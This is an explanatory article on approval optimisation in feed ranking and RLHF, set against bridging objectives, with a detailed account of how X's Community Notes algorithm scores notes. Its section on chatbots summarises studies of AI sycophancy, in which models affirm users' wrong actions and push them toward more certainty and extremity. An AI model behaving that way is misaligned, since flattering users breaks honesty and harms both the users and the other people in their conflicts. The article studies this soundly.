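# Bridging-based and diversity-aware objectives as alternatives to approval optimisation

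## What approval optimisation does, and two alternatives to it

Approval optimisation means ranking content, or training an AI model, to maximise positive reactions, either from each user or on average across all users. Social media companies do it when they order posts by how likely each user is to like, share or reply to them. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT do it when they train a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Researchers have proposed two kinds of alternative. A bridging objective scores an item higher when people who usually disagree with each other both endorse it. The best-known working example is Community Notes, which X (formerly Twitter) uses to add user-written context to posts. A diversity-aware objective rewards keeping several views present or represented, whether or not people with opposing views agree.

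### Ranking by engagement, training on preferences

X's feed is easy to describe because the company publishes code for it, most recently in a series of releases that began, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports, on 20 January 2026. For each user and each candidate post, a model predicts the probability of every action the user might take: liking, replying, reposting and so on. The final score, according to the description that X supplies with the code, is a weighted combination of these probabilities:

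$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

Here $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $k$ on post $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. An earlier release, in 2023, listed them. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a like is worth half a retweet, a reply is worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answers is worth 75. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it. Measured in retweets, and ignoring every other action, the post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32. A second post, which the same user has only a 2% chance of liking but a 3% chance of replying to, scores 0.82 and ranks much higher. The formula gives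 furious and friendly replies the same weight.

Language models go through a similar process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to a prompt and a person says which is better. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of such choices, so that it gives any answer a numerical score. Finally they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices, as Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, explains, is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. In its shortest form it reads

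$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two answers to the same prompt, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards that the reward model gives them. Only the gap between the two rewards counts. A gap of zero means that people choose each answer half the time, and a gap of one means that they choose the better-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Fitting consists of finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

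The formula does not include which labeller made each choice. If 60 out of 100 labellers firmly prefer the first answer and the other 40 firmly prefer the second, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41. The gap is the same if all 100 labellers barely care and each would pick the first answer six times in ten. A reward model fitted this way therefore gives the same result for a divided public as for a lukewarm one, and a language model that maximises the reward will favour the first answer in both cases.

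"The average user" is also, at best, a loose description of what a reward model represents. Yang used questions from American opinion surveys to compare the answers that seven open-source reward models scored highly with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely a model matched the public depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of the groups was fairly stable across models (mean rank correlation of 0.67). The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education.

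In both systems, the score depends on a single item and the reaction it gets. The score does not account for how the item affects relations between the person who approves of it and everyone else.

### One hundred people and three answers

A small example shows how approval optimisation can go wrong. Of 100 people, 60 belong to group A and 40 to group B, and the two groups usually disagree. A contested question has three possible answers.

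| Answer | Approval in A | Approval in B | Average over all 100 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 10% | 61% | 10% | 0.095 |
| Q | 60% | 55% | 58% | 55% | 0.330 |
| R | 5% | 95% | 41% | 5% | 0.048 |

P has the highest average approval, with 57 people in A and 4 in B approving it. That is three more people than approve Q, and 36 of the 40 members of B get an answer they do not approve.

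Personalisation raises approval, but it shows the two groups different answers, and almost everyone in each group rejects the other's answer. If each user gets their own group's favourite, A sees P, B sees R, and 95 people out of 100 approve of what they see. That is far more than would approve of any single answer.

The last two columns of the table show rules that count each group's approval separately. The minimum rule, also called maximin, scores each answer by its approval rate in the group that likes it least, and picks the answer with the highest score. Developers can train language models on this rule. The product rule multiplies the two groups' approval rates. Both rules pick Q, the only answer that a majority of each group approves. They are examples of diverse approval, the most common kind of bridging objective, in which an item needs support from each of several opposed groups.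 However, only 58 people approve of Q, whereas 95 approve of the answer they get under personalisation.

A diversity-aware objective instead favours showing P and R side by side. At least 95% of each group then find something they approve of, and nobody has to compromise. The pair keeps the disagreement visible, whereas Q presents whatever common ground exists and omits the views each group holds most warmly. Which is better depends on the task. A platform that must decide whether to attach a particular note to a post cannot show two incompatible verdicts, but someone who asks what the arguments over abortion are would be badly served by a single paragraph that both camps can accept. Showing a pair of answers is also risky, because almost everyone who sees it will see something they reject.

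In this example, whether the average fails depends on the group sizes. If the approval rates stay the same, the average also picks Q when A makes up between about 42% and 56% of the population, and otherwise it picks the larger group's favourite. The minimum and the product pick Q whatever the sizes, even if B has only four members. The main objection to them is that a very small group can block an answer that nearly everyone else likes, which gives a good deal of power to whoever decides which groups count.

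The two rules can also disagree with each other. If 80% of A and 50% of B approve a fourth answer, S, the minimum rule still selects Q (55% against 50%), but the product rule now selects S (0.40 against 0.33), because a large gain in one group can outweigh a small loss in the other.

The name for the first remedy comes from Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. His *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) used the term for ranking that rewards "positive interactions across diverse audiences", and contrasted it with ranking by engagement, which he thought encourages divisiveness. He did not think that letting users choose their own feed would be enough. It might improve what each reader sees, but politicians and journalists would still get attention by attacking the other side. He also distinguished bridging from showing people the other side's posts, which some evidence suggests can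 increase polarisation.

### What engagement ranking does on X

Ovadya assumed that the choice of ranking system affects social division, and noted that scholars disagreed about how much. Better evidence is now available, nearly all of it from X, and it is more mixed than the case for bridging might suggest.

There is decent evidence that engagement is a poor guide even to what the individual wants. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a short paper in *PNAS*, reports a study of 715 American users of X, recruited in September and October 2024 with quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship. Participants filled in a standard inventory of 19 personal values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they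 had chosen, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm fills. Posts from followed accounts reflected users' stated values. The values in posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with the user's own.

Replies are the likely cause of the mismatch. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the mismatch appears when people comment on posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seems to learn more from them than from more common reactions, so a user who argues with an infuriating post sees more infuriating posts. Stanford's own account, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), makes the broader claim that users generally engage more with content they disagree with, but the narrower claim about replies is safer.

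The effect was stronger for Democrats, and Epstein could not say why. There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may argue with it more. The study is observational, so it cannot determine the reason, and it covers the feed as it was in 2024. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in August 2026 that the company had since given the reply predictor a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. 404 Media reports no independent check of that figure.

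An earlier audit comes closer to measuring harm to people other than the user. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed, in a test with a preregistered analysis. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. When Milli and colleagues instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, angry and partisan content became less common.

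A better measure of individual approval would probably fix part of the problem, but it may not be enough. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that users steer by putting weights on their own values. In two controlled experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could use the controls to get feeds that matched those values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. In the example above, however, a feed that matches people's values may just deliver P to A and R to B more reliably. Epstein himself told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a frightening prospect.

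Whether engagement ranking changes political attitudes is a separate question that needs an experiment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, without the company's involvement. Their main sample was 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately.

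Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. People who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and some users began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect because those accounts stay in a person's feed.

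Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, meaning dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Switching the algorithm on changed their combined index of partisanship and affective polarisation by −0.004 standard deviations, and switching it off changed the index by 0.002. These estimates are precise enough to take the null result seriously. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which also replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, had likewise found no effect on polarisation.

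This weakens the argument for replacing engagement ranking on the grounds that it makes partisans hate each other. The shift in opinion is real, but it is a different kind of effect and is hard to attribute to the objective alone. Among political posts, X's algorithm favoured conservative ones, and Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture.

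A third experiment did change affective polarisation, by targeting particular posts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, researchers altered the feeds of 1,256 American X users in real time during the 2024 campaign. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility became less negative about the opposing party, and those who saw more became more negative. The researchers compared the size of the shift to about three years of ordinary change in the United States. The experiment's paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), suggests that its result differs from the null results because returning to chronological order is a blunt intervention whose effects are spread across all kinds of content.

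That seems right, because people choose to follow plenty of hostile accounts, so a chronological feed also contains hostility. Hostile posts can evidently make people dislike each other more. The 2023 experiment tested whether X's engagement ranking had this effect compared with a chronological feed, and did not find that it did.

### What agreeable chatbots do

The corresponding worry about AI assistants is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. If people favour agreement when they compare answers, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement higher too.

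*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines whether sycophancy harms people outside the conversation. It first shows that sycophancy is common, with 11 leading models affirming users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

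They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. The harm here falls on the other person in the conflict. Still, these are statements of intention, and the comparison is between two chatbots, so we don't know how people would have felt without one.

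The main evidence for concern about political views is a preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while people's enjoyment came from validation. Participants also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which makes such judgements an unpromising basis for human feedback.

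The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a pool of thirty, including splitting money, choosing investments and supporting public policies. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making their final choice. The ordinary model was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82.3% expected it to push those choices apart.

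The more sycophantic version did less to bring people together, but even it did not polarise them relative to no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that a flattering adviser still tells people things they had not thought of, and that on average this information outweighs the flattery.

These results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Rathje and colleagues studied attitudes on heated political issues, while Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices, mostly on matters where people have no side to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that the standard models in the Rathje experiments, which had no special instructions, did not affect political attitudes. So a chatbot can make people more extreme if someone sets it up to agree with them, but there is little sign so far that ordinary assistants do so on average.

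The evidence that chatbots make people more certain is stronger. People became more certain in the Rathje experiments and more convinced that they were in the right in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, confidence rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. Some of that increase was justified, because people with a chatbot were also more accurate on the tasks with a correct answer.

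The evidence on what users want also appears to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, and they warn that developers therefore have little reason to fix the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings can both be true if people like a fair amount of agreement but dislike more than that. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that existing models are already near the level people like. If so, training on user approval would not make assistants steadily more flattering, but it would give developers no reason to make them less so.

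## How Community Notes scores a note

X says it will show a community note publicly "if enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. It does not ask contributors about their politics, so it infers who normally disagrees with whom from their past ratings alone. It does this with matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of ratings using a few learned numbers for each rater and each note. Film services use the same method to predict what each customer will enjoy, whereas Community Notes uses it to find the support for a note that individual taste does not explain.

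### From proposal to display

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and the algorithm records these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. A new note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". If its score rises high enough, it gets Helpful status and X shows it to everyone under the post.

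Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) first described the method in *Birdwatch*, which was the name of Community Notes at the time. Their algorithm ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have made fewer than ten. It fits the model to the remaining ratings and gives each note a provisional status. Then it compares each rater's early ratings with those statuses and drops anyone who matched them less than 66% of the time. It also drops people whose own notes have mostly scored badly. In 2022 these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The algorithm then fits the model again to the remaining ratings, and this second fit decides each note's status.

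The comparison uses only ratings made before a note had a status, so raters could not copy it. It still gives more weight to people who tend to agree with the eventual consensus, and the ratings of someone who is often in the minority can be ignored entirely.

The algorithm has to account for a skewed set of raters, because contributors choose what to rate. Wojcik and colleagues found that most ratings came from people who came across the post during normal Twitter use, so followers of the post's author were much more likely to rate a note on it. A simple percentage of Helpful ratings would therefore depend heavily on whose followers rated the note. Birdwatch initially used such a percentage but dropped it in early 2022.

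A note can also lose its status, because people keep rating it and X keeps recalculating its score until the note is two weeks old. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that became Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The note lost that status about a day later, after the man who posted the claim had asked his Telegram subscribers to rate the note down.

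Most notes never become Helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and X's Community Notes team, counted 1.85 million notes in the public data up to January 2025. Of these, 7.9% were rated Helpful, 4.0% were rated Not Helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

### The model and its thresholds

The model predicts each rating by adding three numbers to the product of two others:

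$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$. The constant $\mu$ captures how favourable ratings are in general, and $i_u$ captures how generous the rater is. The rater factor $f_u$ is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints that runs through zero, and $f_n$ is the note's position on the same scale. Their product raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. For example, if a note's factor is 0.8, the product adds 0.4 to the predicted rating from a rater at +0.5 and subtracts 0.4 from that of a rater at −0.5.

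The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note intercept, the part of a note's support that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. Community Notes uses it as the helpfulness score.

Nobody sets any of these numbers by hand. The algorithm looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{(u,n)}\Big[(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+\lambda_i\,(\mu^2+i_u^2+i_n^2)+\lambda_f\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)\Big]$$

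The sum runs over all the ratings in the data. Its first term is the squared gap between the actual rating $r_{un}$ and the prediction. The other terms are penalties that grow as the learned numbers move away from zero. This standard technique, called regularisation, stops a model from fitting a handful of ratings too closely. Wojcik and colleagues set $\lambda_i$ at 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ at 0.03.

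The penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size, so the algorithm attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before it attributes any to a note's helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues chose this difference because they preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones.

In the 2022 version, a note became Helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if its intercept was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. Selvam and colleagues still give 0.40 as the usual threshold for Helpful status, and the same value appears in X's published code (*sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py*).

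The lower threshold has changed, and the same file now sets it at −0.05 for a note with a factor of zero and lowers it by 0.8 times the size of the factor. A note with a factor of 0.5 therefore has to fall below −0.45 for X to label it Not Helpful. A strongly partisan note that half the raters dislike will usually stay in "Needs More Ratings".

The formula does not measure how good a rater's judgement is. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has allowed for viewpoint, it gives all raters equal influence. A contributor who checks every source counts as much as one who guesses, provided both get through the filters. Goyal and colleagues propose adding a quality term for each rater.

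### Why one-sided support does not count

To see the effect of the penalties, suppose the raters' numbers are fixed and only the note's intercept and factor are unknown. Scoring the note then means fitting a straight line to a scatter of points, one for each rater, where $x$ is the rater factor and $y$ is the rating minus $(\mu+i_u)$. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at $x=0$ is the note intercept, which is roughly the support to expect from a rater in the middle.

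Fitting a line with penalties on its slope and height is called ridge regression. With the penalties applied once per rating, as in the total above, the intercept is

$$i_n=\frac{(\overline{x^2}+\lambda_f)\,\bar y-\bar x\,\overline{xy}}{(\overline{x^2}+\lambda_f)(1+\lambda_i)-\bar x^2}$$

where a bar means the average over the note's ratings.

Suppose that every rater stands at either −0.5 or +0.5 and that $\mu+i_u$ is 0.2 for all of them. A Helpful rating then has a height of 0.8 and a Not Helpful rating a height of −0.2. If eight people at +0.5 rate a note Helpful and two people at −0.5 rate it Not Helpful, the averages are $\bar x=0.3$, $\overline{x^2}=0.25$, $\bar y=0.6$ and $\overline{xy}=0.34$. The top of the fraction is 0.28 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.066, the bottom is 0.28 × 1.15 − 0.09 = 0.232, and the intercept is 0.28. The same calculation for other patterns of rating gives:

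| Who rates the note, and how | Share of Helpful ratings | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each side, all Helpful | 100% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers, each side 80% Helpful | 80% | 0 | 0.52 |
| One side only, all Helpful | 100% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Eight Helpful from one side, two Not Helpful from the other | 80% | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Equal numbers, one side all Helpful, the other all Not Helpful | 50% | 0.89 | 0.26 |

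Only the top two notes reach 0.40. The second and fourth notes both have 80% approval, but the second has supporters and critics on both sides, while the fourth divides people exactly by viewpoint. When more people from the supporting side turn out, raising approval from 50% to 80%, the intercept rises only from 0.26 to 0.28. The line has to pass near the same two clusters of points however many people are in each, so its height in the middle barely changes.

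The note that only one side has rated is a different case, because no one has objected to it. Its ratings fit a high flat line as well as they fit a lower, sloping one, so the penalties determine which line fits best overall. Raising the prediction for people at +0.5 by some amount $s$ through the intercept adds a penalty of 0.15$s^2$. Doing so through the factor, which has to rise by 2$s$, adds 0.03 × (2$s$)², or 0.12$s^2$. The total penalty is smallest when the intercept provides four ninths of the increase and the factor provides the rest. More ratings from the same side would not be enough for the note to pass, because even if there were so many that the penalties became negligible, the intercept would only reach 0.36.

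Selvam and colleagues report that $\mu$ and $i_u$ each average about 0.17 in X's data, which makes the sum 0.34 rather than 0.2. The larger sum lowers every intercept in the table but leaves the order unchanged, and the note with 80% approval on each side then scores exactly 0.40.

With equal numbers of raters at −0.5 and +0.5, the intercept in Community Notes depends on the average of the two sides' approval rates, whereas a maximin rule would depend only on the lower rate. In practice, the high threshold makes up for much of the difference. When $\mu+i_u$ is 0.34, the two rates have to average 80% for a note to be shown, so a note that everyone on one side likes still needs 60% approval from the other. The compromise answer Q from the earlier example, with approval of 60% and 55%, would score higher than its partisan rivals but still fall well short of the threshold.

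Because the model fits a line to the ratings, a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's intercept. Suppose ten people at +0.5 have all rated a note Helpful, giving it an intercept of 0.33, and an eleventh person, further out at +1, rates it Not Helpful. The intercept rises to 0.57. The new rating lowers the right-hand end of the line and flattens its slope, so support that the model had attributed to viewpoint now counts as helpfulness. If the eleventh person had rated the note Helpful, the intercept would have risen only to 0.39. Selvam and colleagues derive the general condition for this effect, which requires the existing raters to be tightly bunched on one side and the new rater to be further out on the same side. They call it "arguably an undesirable property".

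### Notes with few ratings

The table describes a note with a typical number of ratings. Notes with fewer ratings do worse. Selvam and colleagues explain that X's live system scales each note's penalty to the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset, not to the note's own number of ratings. Each new rating adds evidence while the penalty stays the same, so when a note has few ratings, the penalty outweighs the evidence and pulls both of the note's numbers towards zero.

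For a note with unanimous support from equal numbers on both sides, again with $\mu+i_u=0.2$, the intercept becomes

$$i_n=\frac{0.8\,N}{N+0.15\,\bar N}$$

where $N$ is the note's own number of ratings and $\bar N$ is the average. The totals that Selvam and colleagues give, 126.9 million ratings for 1.85 million notes, put $\bar N$ at about 69. On that figure, a note with five unanimous ratings scores 0.26, as low as an average note that splits people down the middle. With ten it scores 0.39 and just misses the threshold, with twenty it scores 0.53, and with 200 it scores 0.76. These are illustrations, since X's filters change the average, but they show why so many reasonable notes sit in "Needs More Ratings" indefinitely.

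Shrinkage is well justified because five Helpful ratings could easily be a fluke, and a score near zero reflects that uncertainty. The drawback is that a good note has to wait for more ratings, and this delay matters more on a fast-moving post.

Raters also have to rate many notes before their factor can move far from zero. Someone who has rated only a dozen has a factor close to zero whatever their opinions, so the algorithm treats their support for a note as support from the middle.

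### Requirements on top of the core model

To earn Helpful status on X, a note needs a high intercept and a note factor between −0.5 and +0.5. The three divided or one-sided notes in the table would fail both tests.

Neither test detects one-sided support from people near the centre. If all of a note's supporters stood at +0.1, the intercept would be 0.67 and the note factor 0.33, both acceptable, though nobody on the negative side had endorsed it. X therefore requires a minimum number of Helpful ratings from raters with positive factors and from raters with negative factors. According to Selvam and colleagues, the minimum is four from each side, and sometimes more. This is the system's only direct check for support on both sides, and it is fairly crude, since a rater at −0.01 counts toward the negative side as much as one at −0.9.

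Raters can also attach tags to explain their rating, such as "Sources not included or unreliable". If a note collects an unusual number of critical tags, the threshold for showing it rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

Other rules keep notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing. When a note first qualifies as Helpful, X waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings before showing it, and up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will lose the status. Once X has shown a note, the note's intercept may have to drop below 0.39 rather than 0.40 before X takes it down. X also has several safeguards against coordinated rating.

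X revises these rules often. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced in November 2025 that it would pilot a new way to combine note scores, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. The basic equation and the 0.40 threshold have been in place since 2022, but X has added many conditions around them.

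### What the rater factor measures

The algorithm places people along a line based only on who tends to like the same notes, without labels such as "Democrat" or "conservative". Which end is positive is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every factor leaves all the predictions unchanged.

In practice, X's factor appears to be political. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that compared the factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it follows the left–right scale, and partly also a scale of hostility to elites. But Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, warn against treating factors as direct measures of ideology, because factors are patterns of rating behaviour and may reflect other kinds of disagreement.

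The people who rate most have the most influence on which divide the system bridges. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1% of raters supply 23% of all ratings and the most active 10% supply 61.5%. If these raters disagree with each other about different things than the rest of the public does, the system will bridge their divide instead of the public's.

Position on the line strongly affects how often X shows notes on a subject. In the same data, X shows 27% of notes about scams and fraud, which hardly anybody defends, but only about 7% of those on elections and immigration and 6% of those on Israel and Gaza.

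X has kept the model to a single factor. In 2022 the concern was that a more flexible model would overfit, matching chance patterns in a small dataset. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second factor reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add factors as the number of contributors grew.

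Selvam and colleagues now give a different reason for using one dimension, which would still apply with more data. Extra dimensions might capture differences in taste, such as writing style, tone or humour. The system would then count agreement between people who like jokes and people who dislike them as bridging a social divide. In their view, one dimension works because it captures the main disagreement, which is usually political.

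### A second line of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor for each rater and each note is enough. They refitted the basic model with two factors for each, using X's public data from June 2026, which contained 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters.

A model with more parameters always fits its own data better, so the useful test is how well it predicts ratings left out of the fitting. On a smaller release of data from July 2026, the typical prediction error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor reduced the error in all five random splits of the data, while the third made almost no difference. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, the second factor's advantage disappeared.

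The second factor cuts the error by 6%. In a 2022 test, a second factor cut it by 4%, which Wojcik and colleagues regarded as negligible. The two figures come from very different datasets and are not strictly comparable, but the gain from a second factor was probably always modest. There are now enough ratings to be confident that the gain is real.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the main axis as left against right and the other as trust in institutions, such as health agencies, official statistics and the mainstream press. They base this on the finding that notes about immigration, elections and guns divide raters almost entirely along the political axis, while notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the trust axis. Among people who have rated at least 50 notes, positions form two camps on the political axis but a continuous gradient on the trust axis.

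Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the second factor only records which subjects people rate. They learned raters' positions from notes on eight other subjects and used those positions to predict ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes. A second rater dimension still improved the predictions, and by more than the first did, reducing the error on COVID notes from 0.335 to 0.271. People therefore seem to carry some second viewpoint from one subject to another.

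The label "institutional trust" is much less well supported. The dimension that transferred between subjects correlated only weakly with the supposed trust axis, and equally weakly with the political one. Andreou and Sirivianos did not measure anyone's trust, and they acknowledge that part of the axis may reflect differences between regions and languages.

### What happens to disagreements off the main line

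Notes that divide people along the trust axis rarely appear on X. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least by politics and looked at those with at least 100 ratings. X had published 71.5% of the notes that also caused little disagreement on the trust axis, and 11.7% of those that caused the most disagreement on that axis.

Adding a second axis to X's model would not get these notes published, as the worked example shows. Suppose that half of the people on each political side rate a note Helpful, and that the two halves differ in their trust in institutions. With one axis, the note has 50% approval on both sides and gets an intercept of 0.26. A second axis would explain who disagrees and why, but support in the middle would be no greater, so the intercept would still be 0.26. Andreou and Sirivianos found the same in the real data, where these notes had low intercepts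 in both versions of the model. They say that X's present rule would not publish the notes under a two-axis model either.

Adding a second axis would change the score of a note that only people at one end of that axis have rated. For example, left-wing and right-wing people who trust institutions might all rate a note Helpful, while people who distrust institutions don't rate it. With one axis, the note has balanced, unanimous support and scores 0.70. It would score 0.33 if the model had a second axis for trust in institutions and the same penalties, because its support would then count as one-sided. Under the current rule, X would therefore probably show fewer notes if the trust axis were added.

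Adding more axes would not by itself solve the opposite problem, where a note bridges a real disagreement but gets no credit for it. Two people on the left may disagree deeply about whether to believe health authorities. If both find a note helpful, the model does not count this as bridging, because they have the same position on the political line. X could give the note credit only by changing the rule to accept agreement across either divide, which would be more lenient than the present system. Requiring agreement across both would be stricter. Andreou and Sirivianos recommend more dimensions but leave the choice of rule open.

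Whether X should leave out a note that infuriates people who distrust institutions depends on what the notes are for. If X wants to show only context that hardly anyone will reject, leaving it out is correct. If the purpose is to correct false claims about vaccines, the people most likely to believe those claims can in effect block the correction.

### Countries and languages

A single worldwide line fits disputes within one country even less well. An argument between two Turkish parties need not resemble one between Democrats and Republicans, and an American rater's factor is weak evidence of where that person would stand on the Turkish dispute.

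X's solution is to run several models with one axis each, rather than one model with several axes. It sorts contributors into groups by region, country or language and fits a separate model to each group's ratings, so a model's axis can be whatever divides that group. In the code, a group model can score a note only if a member of the group wrote it and at least 80% of its ratings come from the group. A companion file, *sourcecode/scoring/mf_topic_scorer.py*, sets up similar models for particular topics, and at most one of them scores any given note.

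This approach needs a large enough group, which smaller languages often lack. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.33 million. X had assigned hardly any of these to a group, and no group model had determined the status of any of the 149 it published. Greek notes were less politically divisive than average, yet X published only 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes.

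The main reason was a shortage of ratings. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for notes overall, so the pull towards zero affects Greek notes more. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%, closing the gap. The Korean rate rose from 14.2% to 22.8% after the same adjustment. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the worldwide rate, at 9.3%.

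These adjusted figures probably make the system look slightly better than it is. Publication attracts ratings, so a high count is partly a result of being published, and the method identified languages by their scripts and accents, which confuses some of them. Still, the evidence suggests that notes in small languages go unpublished mainly because too few people rate them, not because the formula scores them differently. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest recruiting more raters in those languages or using machine translation so that others can rate the notes. They advise against lowering the threshold for small communities, where a coordinated group would be easiest to assemble.

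## Bridging scores for public forums and social media feeds

Community Notes collects ratings made specifically to judge notes, but most forums and feeds have to use other data, such as likes, replies, votes on short statements or the text of posts. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe several ways to turn such data into a bridging score. They define the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, and treat each score as an imperfect proxy for it.

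### Four signals

To measure diverse approval, a platform needs to record who approved each item and estimate who usually disagrees with whom. An item's score rises with support from each side. An early working version was YourView, an Australian policy forum launched in 2012. Participants gained credibility when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments, and support from credible people counted for more. For each proposal, YourView published both the plain percentage in favour and a percentage that gave more weight to credible participants.

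The weakness of diverse approval is that people can approve of something for reasons unrelated to the divide. Puppy videos do well with both left and right, but promoting them doesn't improve political discussion. Some people on the left and right may also share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that expresses it could score well.

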